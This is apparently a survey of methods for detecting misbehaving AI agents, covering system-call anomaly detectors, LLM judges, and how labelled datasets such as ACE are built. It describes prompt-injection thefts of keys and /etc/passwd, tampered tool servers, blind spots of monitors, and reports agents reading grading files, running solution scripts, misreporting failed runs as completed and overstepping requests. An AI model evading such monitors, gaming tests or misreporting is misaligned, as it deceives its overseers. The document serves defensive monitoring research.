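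A detector that averages surprise over all the calls in a long session can miss a short theft. In King and colleagues' corpus, the average session has about 3,500 calls. If ordinary calls in a session of that length average 1 bit of surprise and four calls of a theft have 7 bits each, the theft raises the session's average from 1 bit to only 1.007. Detectors therefore look for the highest surprise in a short stretch of the trace, much as stide looks for bursts of mismatches.

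Warrender and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, which moves between unobserved states, usually about 40 in their experiments. Each state has its own probabilities for the next call and the next state. They flagged a call if the model could produce it only through an improbable step. The model can tolerate small variations like the harmless edit. If the training traces contain a call once, three times and four times in a row, the model will probably also accept it twice in a row, while stide reports mismatches. In the researchers' data, such mismatches were always false alarms.

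The hidden Markov model was on average the most accurate of the four methods compared, but training it on the largest data set took about two months. Stide did nearly as well and took only a few hours to train. Neural networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence one item at a time, can supply the same probabilities.

Warrender and colleagues also tested a simpler use of probability, treating a stored window as a mismatch if it made up less than 0.001% of the training data. This consistently did worse than the other methods. A few sequences can dominate a long trace and make other normal sequences look rare. This happened in one recording of the screen-lock program xlock, where the same five calls repeated over and over.

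### Whether an agent has a stable normal

All these methods assume that future satisfactory behaviour will look like past satisfactory behaviour. Before 1996, most anomaly detectors modelled the habits of users, and critics complained that users' erratic behaviour caused false alarms. Forrest and colleagues chose server programs because these repeat a limited set of tasks, often with little variation. An AI agent's behaviour varies more like a user's than a server program's. It may fix a bug in the morning and analyse sales figures in the afternoon. Even on the same task, one run may search the files with `grep` and another with a short Python script, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

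Forrest and colleagues based their method on two expectations. The first was that a program's short sequences of system calls stay consistent, because its code is fixed and makes those calls at fixed places. This still holds for `grep` when an agent runs it, but a whole session also depends on which programs the model runs. The second was that an attack forces a program into unusual behaviour. But an agent can steal a key by running unmodified copies of `cat` and `curl`, and each may produce only sequences that it also produces in satisfactory sessions.

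`ls` and `ftp` were harmless, yet a far larger share of their windows was missing from the sendmail database than in any of the attacks on sendmail. If a detector stored one set of windows for everything an agent does, the agent could set off the same kind of alarm by starting a program for the first time. Hofmeyr and colleagues kept a separate database for each program and planned to switch databases whenever one program started another. That would help with common tools, but a program that the agent has just written has no database. If that program is a Python script, the database for Python would have to cover every script that the agent might write.

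An operator can test whether an agent's normal behaviour stabilises by counting the new system-call sequences each additional session adds. In sendmail's test traces, almost no new sequences appeared after about 3,000 calls. Warrender and colleagues stopped collecting training data when fewer than one new sequence appeared per ten traces. If an agent keeps producing new sequences after thousands of satisfactory sessions, it will also keep producing harmless mismatches. Switching to another modelling method may not help much, since Warrender and colleagues found that results varied more between programs than between methods. They attributed the differences in false positives mainly to the complexity of the programs and their environments.

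Even a simple program behaves differently from site to site. Only 29% of the lpr sequences recorded at MIT also occurred at the University of New Mexico, although both sites ran the same version on the same operating system. Forrest and colleagues consider this variation an advantage, because an attacker cannot know what a particular detector has stored. The variation also means each site has to collect its own training data.

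Security teams report mixed success in defining normal behaviour for agents. Abnormal AI, a company that sells behavioural security software, published a survey on this in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that nearly half of respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at setting and maintaining a baseline for agents, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective. IT Brew, a trade publication, describes the finding more mildly, saying that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour. It gives the sample as 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

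The survey comes from a vendor whose products address this problem, and it measures opinions, not detection rates. The difficulty may also be partly organisational. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies often lack a good inventory of their agents, and she recommended that each agent's owner define what is normal for it. This is much harder for a general coding agent, whose owner doesn't know what users will ask for, than for an agent that files the same report every night.

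### Profiles for tasks and requests

One reply is to build a separate profile for each kind of task, as Hofmeyr and colleagues did for each program. A profile for dependency updates could accept package downloads, while a profile for text edits could flag them. This suits agents with a few recurring tasks, but it leaves any task that fits none of the profiles without a baseline, and it divides the training data. An operator with 2,000 satisfactory sessions spread evenly over 40 kinds of task has only 50 for each. The profile for lpr, a far simpler program, still raised a false alarm on one job in 100 after training on 700 jobs.

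A more flexible reply is to have the model estimate the probability of a trace given what the user asked for. Suppose that the agent uploads a file in 2% of all satisfactory sessions. If the model ignores the request, every upload has a surprise of 5.6 bits. Now suppose that uploads occur in 90% of satisfactory sessions where the user asked the agent to publish something, and in 0.1% of those where the user asked it to correct a typo. If the model takes the request into account, the surprise is 0.15 bits in the first case and 10 bits in the second.

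Requests are free text, however, and users rarely word them the same way twice. The detector therefore needs a way to recognise similar past requests. For a request unlike any in the training data, it has to infer from the wording which actions the user would accept.

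## The case for judging content and purpose

A practical reason to use a language model as a detector is that it can interpret a request that no past user has made. Supporters also argue on principle that a detector has to read the request, the tool calls and their results, because whether an action is acceptable depends on what the user asked for and what the operator permits. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of an agent that deletes emails, which may be right or wrong depending on what the emails contain, whether the goal is to clear out rubbish or to erase something sensitive, and whether the account is for work or personal use.

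### The same calls with different labels

Suppose that a company keeps the key to its web host in a file. A developer asks an agent to deploy the company's website, and the agent opens the file, reads the key and sends it to the host to start the deployment. In another session, a developer asks for a summary of some documents. One of them contains a planted instruction, and the agent opens the same file, reads the key and sends it to an attacker. Both sessions leave the same call names:

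`openat, read, connect, sendto, close`

A classifier that uses only call names must give sessions with identical traces the same score, however it was trained. If 100 sessions leave the same trace and 10 of them are thefts, it can flag all 100 and raise 90 false alarms, or flag none and miss all 10 thefts. More training data would improve its estimate of the 10% theft rate but would not help it separate the thefts from the other sessions.

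The destination address would be enough to detect this theft. But in a third session, the developer asks the agent to prepare the deployment and wait for approval, and the agent deploys immediately. Every system-call argument could be the same as in the satisfactory session.

| | Deployment | Theft | Early deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Deploy the site | Summarise the documents | Prepare the deployment, then wait |
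| File opened | Host key | Host key | Host key |
| Destination | Company's web host | Attacker's server | Company's web host |
| Label | Satisfactory | Non-satisfactory | Non-satisfactory |

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define security as a relation between an action and its context. The context includes the user's prompt, the agent's earlier actions and their results, its memory, the state of its environment, and who may instruct it or access which data. An action is secure only if it has four properties:

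- Task alignment: the agent is pursuing an authorised objective.
- Action alignment: the action serves that objective.
- Source authorisation: the instruction came from an authenticated source.
- Data isolation: information goes only where permissions allow.

The theft fails on source authorisation because the instruction came from a document, and on data isolation because the key went to an outsider. Whether it fails on action alignment depends on which objective the action is judged against. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses whatever objective the agent is currently pursuing, so a hijacked agent passes because sending the key serves its new goal. The theft fails on task alignment instead.

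Siu and colleagues claim that a defence which doesn't check all four properties cannot distinguish attacks from legitimate actions that look identical. That is true, but it doesn't establish how common such cases are. King and colleagues' results show that many attacks leave distinctive system calls. The four checks are also hard to carry out. For example, they require knowing which input caused an action, and Siu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect method for this may not exist.

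### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a language model that receives a policy and a session's record in its prompt and returns a verdict, often with a reason and a confidence score. It can work without labelled sessions, although King and colleagues found that adding labelled examples to the prompt made their judges more accurate.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that checks individual actions before they run. The judge's prompt lists kinds of action to block, such as sending internal data outside or disabling logs, along with exceptions and rules for interpreting consent. Under these rules, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

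The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because it might persuade the judge to approve a bad action, and removes tool results because they can carry planted instructions. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, which is direct evidence that a judge needs the user's request. Without tool results, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up.

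In Anthropic's tests, the judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees' agents. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and with so small a sample the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the judge treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

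Whether an action is harmful can also depend on its context. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), uploading code can be routine or a leak depending on whether the destination is private or public. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the judge with synthetic cases, Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more of this information, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another Anthropic test, the judge blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers who saw the same commands as approval prompts caught 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

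### Joining system calls to the conversation

AgentSight, the monitor by Zheng and colleagues, gives a judge both the system calls and the conversation. It copies the agent's prompts and the model's replies in readable form by attaching probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL.

AgentSight then has to work out which reply led to which system calls. It uses three clues:

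- Descent: the process that made the call descends from the agent.
- Time: the call came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching text: a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the call's arguments.

The joined record goes into a prompt that tells a second language model to act as a security analyst. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

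In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README file pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction, presented as a build step. The agent followed it, reading `/etc/passwd`, which lists the machine's user accounts, and sending the file to a collection server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the session a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

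The example shows how a judge can use the request to interpret system calls, but it covers only one attack. Zheng and colleagues also present case studies of an agent stuck in a loop and of six agents working together. They report no recall or false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell how often the judge would flag an unusual but legitimate build.

### Snowflake's review of flagged sessions

Snowflake, a cloud data company, published figures on false alarms in October 2026. Its detector uses messages, tool calls and results to reconstruct the order of objectives, decisions and actions in a session. It looks mainly for users who direct agents towards cyber misuse. Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions that the detector flagged in the company's internal data, checking the original requests, the agents' actions, evidence of authorisation and the outcomes.

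| Finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Most of the flagged sessions resembled attacks but were legitimate work, such as permission checks, troubleshooting and defensive security reviews. Snowflake concluded that "mechanism and model confidence were poor substitutes for context". Before escalating a case, it now plans to establish who owns the task, what they are allowed to do, what they asked for and what happened.

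Snowflake reported these figures from its own traffic and does not present them as the detector's accuracy in production. The detector chose the sessions for review, so the figures can't show how much misbehaviour it missed.

The review supports the argument from context, but it also shows a weakness in LLM judges. The detector already read whole sessions, and 92% of its flags were still on authorised work. An engineer's permission to probe a particular server is often recorded in a ticket or staff directory, which a judge can't consult unless somebody gives it access.

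In a separate trial, Snowflake ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test systems by attacking them. The detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts after taking into account what each was authorised to test. Information about permissions can therefore remove false alarms. Snowflake reports no case in the trial of a tester's agent going beyond its permissions, so the trial doesn't show whether the detector would have caught one.

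### What the transcript leaves out

Those who favour system calls reply that a judge can assess only what its record contains, and a transcript can omit what a subprocess did, as in the attack with `sync_cache.sh`. Anthropic instructs its judge to examine any script the agent wrote earlier in the session before letting it run. This check works only if the transcript contains the script's text, so it would not reveal what a downloaded program does. In a controlled test, *Agent-Warden* used kernel events to reconstruct a chain of processes linked by a file that was missing from the agent's log.

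Even the recorded command may differ from the one that ran. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed commands from real Windows sessions through the software that passes them to the shell. Of the Claude Code shell commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text, 12.0% changed on the way. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action usually ran without any error message. But on Linux, commands that the agent's software passed to the shell as a single argument arrived unchanged, including all 161,214 in one set of Codex sessions.

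The agent's own account can also be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed. A judge that relied on those reports would miss these failures, which is another reason to remove the agent's prose.

Judges also need more computation per session than a classifier such as logistic regression, which uses no tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. If each system-call event took 30 tokens, a judge would have to process about 105,000 tokens for an average session in King and colleagues' corpus before it began its answer.

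Yang and colleagues compared three LLM judges with a direct check of the text that the receiving program got. They tested both on a related task, deciding whether a command failed because of the agent or because software had changed it on its way to the program. Of 56 failures caused by such changes, the best judge identified 29 and the direct check identified 54. The judges used about 20,000 to 43,000 tokens per failure, while the check used none and took 0.1 seconds per shell command. The judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an older model. A newer one might do better, but it would still lack the received text.

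Developers can reduce the cost by merging events, as AgentSight does, or by skipping routine actions. Anthropic's judge does not check file reads or edits inside the project folder. Large companies use judges despite the cost. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' trajectories, and Snowflake processes about 18,000 a day.

### Putting both kinds of evidence into one classifier

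A trained classifier can use the request as well as the system calls. Suppose that *u* is 1 if the trace contains an upload and 0 otherwise, and *a* is 1 if the user asked for an upload and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression might learn:

*z* = −2 + 4*u* − 4*a*

An unrequested upload gives *z* = 2 and a score of 0.88. A requested upload gives *z* = −2 and a score of 0.12, the same as a session with no upload and no request for one. The value of *u* comes from the system calls, which record the upload even if a subprocess made it, and the value of *a* comes from the user's request.

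In this simple model, a request for an upload lowers the score of the whole session, so the classifier would also be less likely to flag an agent that deleted a database. The classifier needs instead to match each kind of action with permission for that action. Decision trees can learn such combinations if the training data contain enough examples. Somebody also has to turn the wording of the request into *a*, perhaps by asking a small language model one narrow question.

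King and colleagues built a classifier of this general type. They combined their 57 system-call features with 29 features from the prompt, tool descriptions, tool calls and results, and the combined set generally performed better than either set alone. The 29 features describe the structure of the text rather than its meaning, so a request to deploy now and a request to wait for approval could produce the same numbers. King and colleagues also trained small language models, with three to eight billion parameters, to classify behaviour from a text version of both kinds of evidence. Text can preserve distinctions that numerical features lose, but running even a small language model takes more compute than running a set of decision trees.

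*Agent-Sentry* (2026) partly matches actions with permissions. It trains a classifier on labelled tool calls, using the user's prompt, the calls made so far and the source of each argument. The classifier can therefore distinguish an address that the user typed from the same address found on an untrusted web page. Because each action has its own label, the classifier can learn to separate an injected action from legitimate ones in the same session.

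However, Agent-Sentry works only on tool calls, so like other transcript monitors, it can't see what subprocesses do. It also instructs the agent to report the source of each argument, which a confused or hijacked agent may get wrong. System calls could provide a partial check on these reports, for example by showing whether the agent opened the file it named as the source.

Adding the request to a classifier's input also makes labelling harder. To label the early deployment correctly, a reviewer has to know that the developer told the agent to wait.

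## How labelled datasets are built from past traces

Supervised training requires correctly labelled past sessions. To label a session like the early deployment, a reviewer has to read the developer's request as well as the trace, and few operators can afford to have people read thousands of sessions that closely. Dataset builders therefore tend to use cheaper labels, which often record something other than whether the operator would have accepted the session.

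### From recordings to labelled units

The builder of a labelled dataset collects traces, cuts them into sessions, chooses the unit to label, defines satisfactory behaviour, labels the units, removes duplicates, and then splits the remaining units into training and test sets.

The way a builder collects traces limits what the labels can cover. Sworna, Mousavi and Babar (2022), in *NLP Methods in Host-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed 20 datasets used to test detectors that treat system calls like words in a text. Recordings from real organisations have a realistic mix of activity but contain few attacks and few kinds of attack. Builders can generate as many attacks as they want on a test bed, but the mix of activity is artificial.

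Traces are easy to cut when each session has its own container, as in ACE. The software there also stops any session that exceeds a time limit, which is 180 seconds by default. An agent that a developer keeps open all day has no such boundary, and a cut between two tasks can separate an act from its consequences. One attack that Bühler and colleagues tested adds a malicious destination to a project's settings for Git, a program that stores versions of code. The harm occurs only when the agent next uploads its work there, which may be in another session.

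A label can apply to a call, a window of calls or a whole session. Labels on single calls would be the most precise, but a call such as `connect` is neither good nor bad by itself. King and colleagues argue that labels are well defined only for whole sessions, because the evidence of an attack may be spread across the trace. But a session label doesn't show where in the trace the harm occurred.

The builder also needs a definition of acceptable behaviour that fits the detector's purpose. Sworna and colleagues list an old dataset of system calls from eight users, in which one user's activity is labelled normal and the other users' activity abnormal. A classifier trained on this dataset learns to recognise that user's activity rather than to detect intrusions.

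### Harmless calls in bad sessions

If a theft takes four of the roughly 3,500 events in an average ACE session, copying the session's label onto every event would mislabel the 3,496 harmless ones, or 99.9% of the session. Labelling windows of ten calls instead helps only slightly. A session of that length has 3,491 such windows, and just 13 of them include any part of a theft that takes four consecutive calls.

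Multiple-instance learning leaves the label on the session and has the training procedure find the windows responsible. It usually assumes that a session is bad if at least one window in it is bad, and good only if every window is good. In the simplest version, the model scores each window and gives the session the highest of these scores:

*p*(session) = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ)

Suppose a bad session contains a package installation with a score of 0.6, a file search with 0.3 and a theft with 0.5. The installation has the highest score, so training at first raises it further. But good sessions also contain installations, and whenever an installation has the highest score in a good session, training lowers its score. After enough sessions, the theft has the highest score in the bad session, because no good session contains a theft that would cause training to lower its score. A later variant,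 attention pooling, replaces the maximum with a weighted average and learns the weights, so several windows can contribute to the session's score.

The method can still flag the wrong window. If every staged theft starts with the same set-up script, that script is also absent from benign sessions, so the model may flag the script instead of the theft. The assumption itself fails when the harm comes from the number of actions. At the 99th percentile, malicious sessions in ACE launched 23,453 programs and benign ones launched 63. Each launch may be harmless even though the total is abnormal.

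King and colleagues tested a multiple-instance model on attacks unlike those in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.55, barely above chance, while a similar network given a summary of the whole session reached 0.84. Locating the bad windows is therefore harder in practice than in the toy example, at least with a few thousand sessions.

### What each kind of label records

Builders have six main sources of labels, and none of them directly measures whether the operator would have accepted a session.

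| Source | What the label records |
|---|---|
| Staged attack | The builder planted something harmful |
| Rule | A call matched a pattern that somebody had thought of |
| Task outcome | The result passed its tests |
| Human review | A person objected to what the record showed |
| Model's verdict | A language model objected to what the record showed |
| Real incident | Somebody noticed the harm and reported it |

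Staging an attack does not guarantee that a run contains misbehaviour, because the agent may ignore what the dataset builder planted. In Bühler and colleagues' security tests, agents received tampered instructions in 25 runs and carried out the attack in 18. Labelling all 25 runs non-satisfactory would have mislabelled seven. The researchers could tell the runs apart because each attack left a specific file on the machine when it ran, and they also inspected the runs by hand.

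Staging can also leave clues that real misbehaviour would not. King and colleagues send all outside connections to a laboratory machine that accepts them, so the connection in a staged theft always succeeds. They acknowledge that the same attack would produce different network calls in real use. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues list such accidental clues to the label among the common faults of intrusion datasets.

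Rules, by contrast, can mislabel every instance of one kind of attack. Bühler and colleagues' rules caught 14 of the 18 attacks and raised no alarm in the other 32 runs, which would be respectable accuracy for a set of labels. But all four misses were the attack on Git's settings, which the rules never caught. An operator who labelled training data with these rules would mark every such attack as satisfactory, and the classifier would learn to accept it.

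This matters because a classifier tolerates random mistakes much better than systematic ones. Suppose that a labeller marks a share *m* of non-satisfactory sessions as satisfactory, and a share *f* of satisfactory sessions as non-satisfactory, with the mistakes falling at random within each group. If *p* is the true probability that a session is non-satisfactory, the probability that its label is 1 is

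(1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*p*

This rises with *p* as long as *m* and *f* add up to less than 1, so a classifier with enough data would still rank the sessions correctly, although its scores would be off. The attack on Git's settings breaks the assumption, because *m* is 1 for that attack and 0 for the others. More data labelled by the same rules would repeat the mistake.

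A language model's verdicts cost less than human review, but they contain systematic errors. When Anthropic's judge missed a dangerous action, it had usually interpreted the user's consent too broadly, and a classifier trained on its verdicts would make the same mistake.

Human reviewers can investigate further, but some sessions stay unclear even to them, as Snowflake found in its review. Reports of real incidents give the most convincing examples, such as the upload to the paste site, but they are few and include only harm that somebody noticed.

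### Passed tests

Task outcomes are convenient labels because benchmarks and many software projects already have automatic tests. Bühler and colleagues measured what such tests can miss. They gave 77 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark to three models running in Codex, and ran each combination of task and model three times. In 88 of the 231 combinations, all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers then independently read summaries of the commands, files and hosts in those runs, and consulted the agent's log when the agent's purpose was unclear.

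In 16 of the 88 combinations (18%), at least one run included activity unrelated to the task. In eight combinations, agents contacted services that the task didn't call for, and in five they explored the surrounding system. In six (7%), all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they read the files used to grade their work. In two combinations with the same model, the agent ran the benchmark's solution script instead of working out the answer.

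The 18% is the share of combinations flagged for at least one offending run, so the share of passing runs with unrelated activity could be anywhere from 6% (16 of 264) to 18% (48 of 264). Some of the flags are debatable. In one run, the agent had to find fabricated citations, got no clear match from a bibliographic database and searched DuckDuckGo instead. The researchers counted the search as unrelated because the task hadn't specified it, but many operators would accept it. Reading the grading files is much harder to defend, yet labels based on test results would still mark those runs as satisfactory.

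Failed tests are no better as evidence of misbehaviour, because an agent can follow every instruction and still fail a hard task. If failed sessions were labelled non-satisfactory, most of the 231 combinations would contain a session with that label, and the classifier might learn to recognise difficult tasks rather than misbehaviour.

### ADFA-LD and LID-DS

Research on system-call detectors has long relied on staged attacks. Gideon Creech and Jiankun Hu published the ADFA-LD dataset in 2013 to replace outdated collections. They recorded an Ubuntu Linux machine during ordinary use, which ranged from web browsing to document preparation, according to Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues. A certified penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, then carried out 60 different attacks. These included password guessing, break-ins over the network, attempts by ordinary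 users to gain root privileges, and attacks that ran the intruder's own code. The attack traces resemble the normal ones more closely than in older collections, which makes the test more realistic.

ADFA-LD's traces omit the arguments of the system calls and the values that the kernel returned, so nobody can check a label by looking up which file a program opened. The toy theft would appear as only five call names. The software and the attacks are also more than a decade old. Because Creech and Hu designed the data for anomaly detectors, the training set contains no attacks. Anyone training a supervised classifier has to divide the attack traces between training and testing, and the results depend on how they divide them.

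Martin Grimmer and colleagues released LID-DS in 2019. It includes the arguments, return values and exact times that ADFA-LD lacks, as well as excerpts of the data that programs read and wrote. Its attacks include guessing passwords and injecting commands into database queries. It also records which thread made each call, a thread being one of several strands of work that a program runs at the same time. A program that handles two files in two threads may produce `open, read, write, open, read, write` in one run and `open, open, read, read, write, write` in the next, depending on how the operating system schedules the threads. A detector that ignores threads can flag this harmless change of order as an anomaly. Sworna and colleagues cite a comparison in which thread information improved accuracy and reduced false alarms.

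LID-DS also avoids a fault in the earlier NGIDS-DS dataset, where several calls share a timestamp and the event numbers sometimes contradict the times, so nobody can reliably reconstruct the order of the calls. But LID-DS is simulated, and its builders chose the mixture of normal use and attacks. Neither it nor ADFA-LD includes an AI agent or a user's request, so they contain no sessions that are non-satisfactory only because the user hadn't authorised them.

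### How ACE assigns its labels

ACE contains 4,047 sessions in which Claude Code ran with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For each session, King and colleagues stored the strace log, the transcript, the list of tools available to the agent and the settings. The attacks follow 17 threat models, which specify how an attack reaches the agent and usually what it aims to do. An attacker may control a tool that the user installs, plant instructions in something the agent reads, or ask for the harmful act directly under an innocent pretext.

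For the attacks through tools, the researchers manually altered the source code of 31 real servers that supply agents with tools. Across all the threat models they made 141 malicious designs, with effects such as stealing credentials, injecting commands, tampering with audit logs and exhausting the machine's resources. They also ran the unmodified tools, which makes it harder for a classifier to succeed just by recognising the tool.

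A planted change alone doesn't make a session malicious, so most designs include a predicate, a test that a program applies to the recorded evidence. A predicate for credential theft might require that a process opened the credentials file and then sent data to the attacker's address. Other predicates count calls, or check for a planted phrase in a tool's description or the agent's reply. The results give four labels, and King and colleagues treat one of them in two ways.

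| Label | What happened | Sessions | Use in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | A planted change was present and the predicate matched | 1,358 | Non-satisfactory |
| Benign | There was no planted change | 1,225 | Satisfactory |
| Dormant | The agent never used the altered tool | 1,002 | Satisfactory |
| Latent, no signature | The agent used the altered tool, but no predicate could ever match | 66 | Satisfactory |
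| Latent, other | The agent used the altered tool, but the predicate didn't match | 396 | Left out |

Only 53% of the sessions labelled satisfactory had no planted change. Counting the dormant sessions as satisfactory is reasonable because the harmful code never ran. The 66 latent sessions without a signature are harder to justify, because the agent did use the altered tool. The planted changes in these sessions manipulate a tool's results, hide messages in whitespace or signal through the timing of calls. An operator who knew this would call the sessions non-satisfactory, but flagging one counts as a false positive. Leaving out the other 396 sessions, a tenth of the corpus, removes ambiguous cases that a detector in real use would have to score.

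King and colleagues checked how much these choices matter by rescoring seven detectors without retraining them. When they counted the ambiguous latent sessions as non-satisfactory, AUROC changed by between −0.045 and +0.010, depending on the detector and the evidence it used. When they also counted the dormant sessions as non-satisfactory, AUROC fell by 0.081 to 0.179. The larger fall is unsurprising, because the detectors had been trained on data that labelled dormant sessions as satisfactory.

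The small change for latent sessions is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers averaged over seven families of attack, and in six of them latent sessions make up less than 13% of the enlarged non-satisfactory class. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.85 in every family, scoring latent sessions at random would lower its average only to about 0.80. XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, fell from 0.850 to 0.830 with both kinds of evidence, so it probably ranks latent sessions better than chance but not as well as confirmed attacks.

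### Labels and features from the same evidence

In 70 of the 141 designs, the predicate uses only system calls. Another 57 use at least some text evidence, and 14 have no predicate. A classifier trained on system calls therefore uses the same evidence that produced many of its labels, so its accuracy might partly reflect how well it reproduces the predicates.

A classifier can't reconstruct the labels completely, because they also depend on whether the researchers had planted something. King and colleagues give "at least three program launches" as an example condition in a predicate. The median benign session launches seven programs, so a classifier that had learned only that condition would flag most benign sessions. The numerical features also omit file names and server addresses, so a classifier may learn that a session contacted unusually many addresses, but it can't detect the particular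 address in the predicate.

The more serious problem is that when a design's predicate checks only system calls, an attack that left no matching call can't become a non-satisfactory example, whatever it did. Recall for these designs therefore measures only what share of the attacks visible in system calls the detector caught. Labelling this way also biases comparisons between system calls and text in favour of system calls.

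King and colleagues checked whether the advantage of system calls over text came only from predicates that read system calls. They rescored the detectors on the 239 malicious sessions whose main effect shows up in the text, alone or together with system calls. If so, the advantage should have shrunk on these sessions. For the small language models, it grew from 0.16–0.23 to 0.37–0.42 on families of attack absent from training. The check isn't conclusive, because some of the 239 sessions also show the effect in system calls, and the ensembles of decision trees did better with text on familiar types of attack.

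In a cleaner design, the planted code would record its own execution, much as the attacks in Bühler and colleagues' tests left a file behind. The builder would use that record to label the trace, then delete every sign of the record from the trace before training.

### Effects and intentions

A more fundamental objection to labelled traces is that a trace doesn't record intent. A deployment made after approval and one made before it can leave the same trace but need different labels. Two companies with different policies could also label the same trace differently, and a classifier trained on their pooled data would learn a mixture of both policies.

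ACE avoids much of this problem by labelling effects, which are easier to check than intentions. Its predicates establish whether credentials went to the attacker's address, not why. Operators who disagree about whether a web search is acceptable will also usually agree that stealing credentials is unacceptable.

The drawback is that ACE's "malicious" sessions are not necessarily ones in which the agent misbehaved. The agent may have done exactly what the user asked while a tampered tool copied credentials in the background, or it may have obeyed a user who requested the harmful act. Every malicious session also includes something the researchers planted, so the corpus has no confirmed case of an agent overstepping on its own initiative, as in the upload to the paste site. A classifier trained on ACE learns to detect attacks that took effect. It may also catch an agent that oversteps by itself,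 especially if the agent touches credentials, but ACE can't be used to test this.

Builders could instead label the session as a whole and store the request and the permissions with each trace. Even research data can lack the request. In ACE, the user's opening request is available for 2,871 of the 4,047 sessions.

### Unlabelled sessions treated as good

An operator often starts with a few confirmed incidents and a large archive of unchecked traces. The simplest approach, labelling the confirmed incidents 1 and everything else 0, mislabels every incident that nobody noticed. Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data, and Charles Elkan and Keith Noto proposed a widely used correction in 2008.

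They assume that the known incidents are a random sample of all incidents, so that reviewers notice each one with the same probability *c*. A classifier trained on the archive doesn't estimate the probability that a session is non-satisfactory. It estimates *g*, the probability that the session is non-satisfactory and that somebody noticed. If *p* is the probability that the operator wants, then

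*g* = *c* × *p*, and therefore *p* = *g* / *c*

Suppose an archive contains 100 non-satisfactory sessions and reviewers have found 25 of them, so *c* is 0.25. A session with a *g* of 0.2 then has a 0.2 / 0.25 = 80% probability of being non-satisfactory. With a threshold of 0.5, an accurate but uncorrected classifier would pass this session and every other one, because *g* can't exceed 0.25.

In practice nobody knows how many bad sessions the archive contains, so Elkan and Noto estimate *c* by averaging *g* over known incidents held out of training. This works if the incidents are unmistakable, because *p* is then close to 1 and *g* is close to *c*. If some incidents look like ordinary work, the estimate is too low, which makes the corrected scores too high.

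Elkan and Noto also offer a way to retrain the classifier. Each unlabelled session enters the training data twice, as non-satisfactory with weight *w* and as satisfactory with weight 1 − *w*, where

*w* = (1 − *c*) / *c* × *g* / (1 − *g*)

For the session above, *w* is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, slightly below 80% because the lack of a report is weak evidence that the session was benign.

Dividing every score by the same *c* doesn't change the order of the sessions, so by itself it can't improve AUROC. The order goes wrong when reviewers notice some kinds of misbehaviour more easily than others. If they notice half of all credential thefts but only 5% of quiet oversteps, a session that is certainly an overstep has a *g* of 0.05, while one with a 20% chance of being a theft has a *g* of 0.10. The possible theft then ranks above the certain overstep, and no single value of *c* can correct that. This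 probably happens with agents, because a leaked key tends to cause damage that people notice, while an unnecessary look through somebody's files may not.

### Duplicates and near-copies

Duplicate traces give common events too much weight. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues describe this problem in KDD99, a widely used collection of network connections, where repeated records biased learning algorithms against rare attacks. Its successor, NSL-KDD, removed the repeats from both the training and test data. Raw traces rarely match exactly, because times and process numbers differ, so a builder has to remove those details before looking for duplicates. With agents, the builder also has to compare the requests. Otherwise the approved deployment and the early one look like duplicates, and deleting either would hide that their labels differ.

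Near-copies cause a less obvious problem, called leakage, when they appear in both the training and test data. The classifier can then score well by recognising a session that closely resembles one it was trained on. Runs of the same task can be similar enough for this to happen. Bühler and colleagues measured how similar runs were in the proportions of commands, files and hosts they used, with 1 meaning identical. With one model, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60. When runs of a very different task replaced one or two of them, the average fell to 0.30.

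Staged attacks are especially prone to leakage because builders reuse each design. ACE's 1,358 malicious sessions come from at most 127 designs, an average of about 11 or more sessions per design. For one test, King and colleagues split the corpus into five parts with the same share of each attack type, but they describe no rule for keeping sessions of one design together. If ten other sessions share its design and each is assigned to a part at random, the chance that a test session has none of them in the training data is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. High scores on this test may therefore come partly from recognising designs seen in training.

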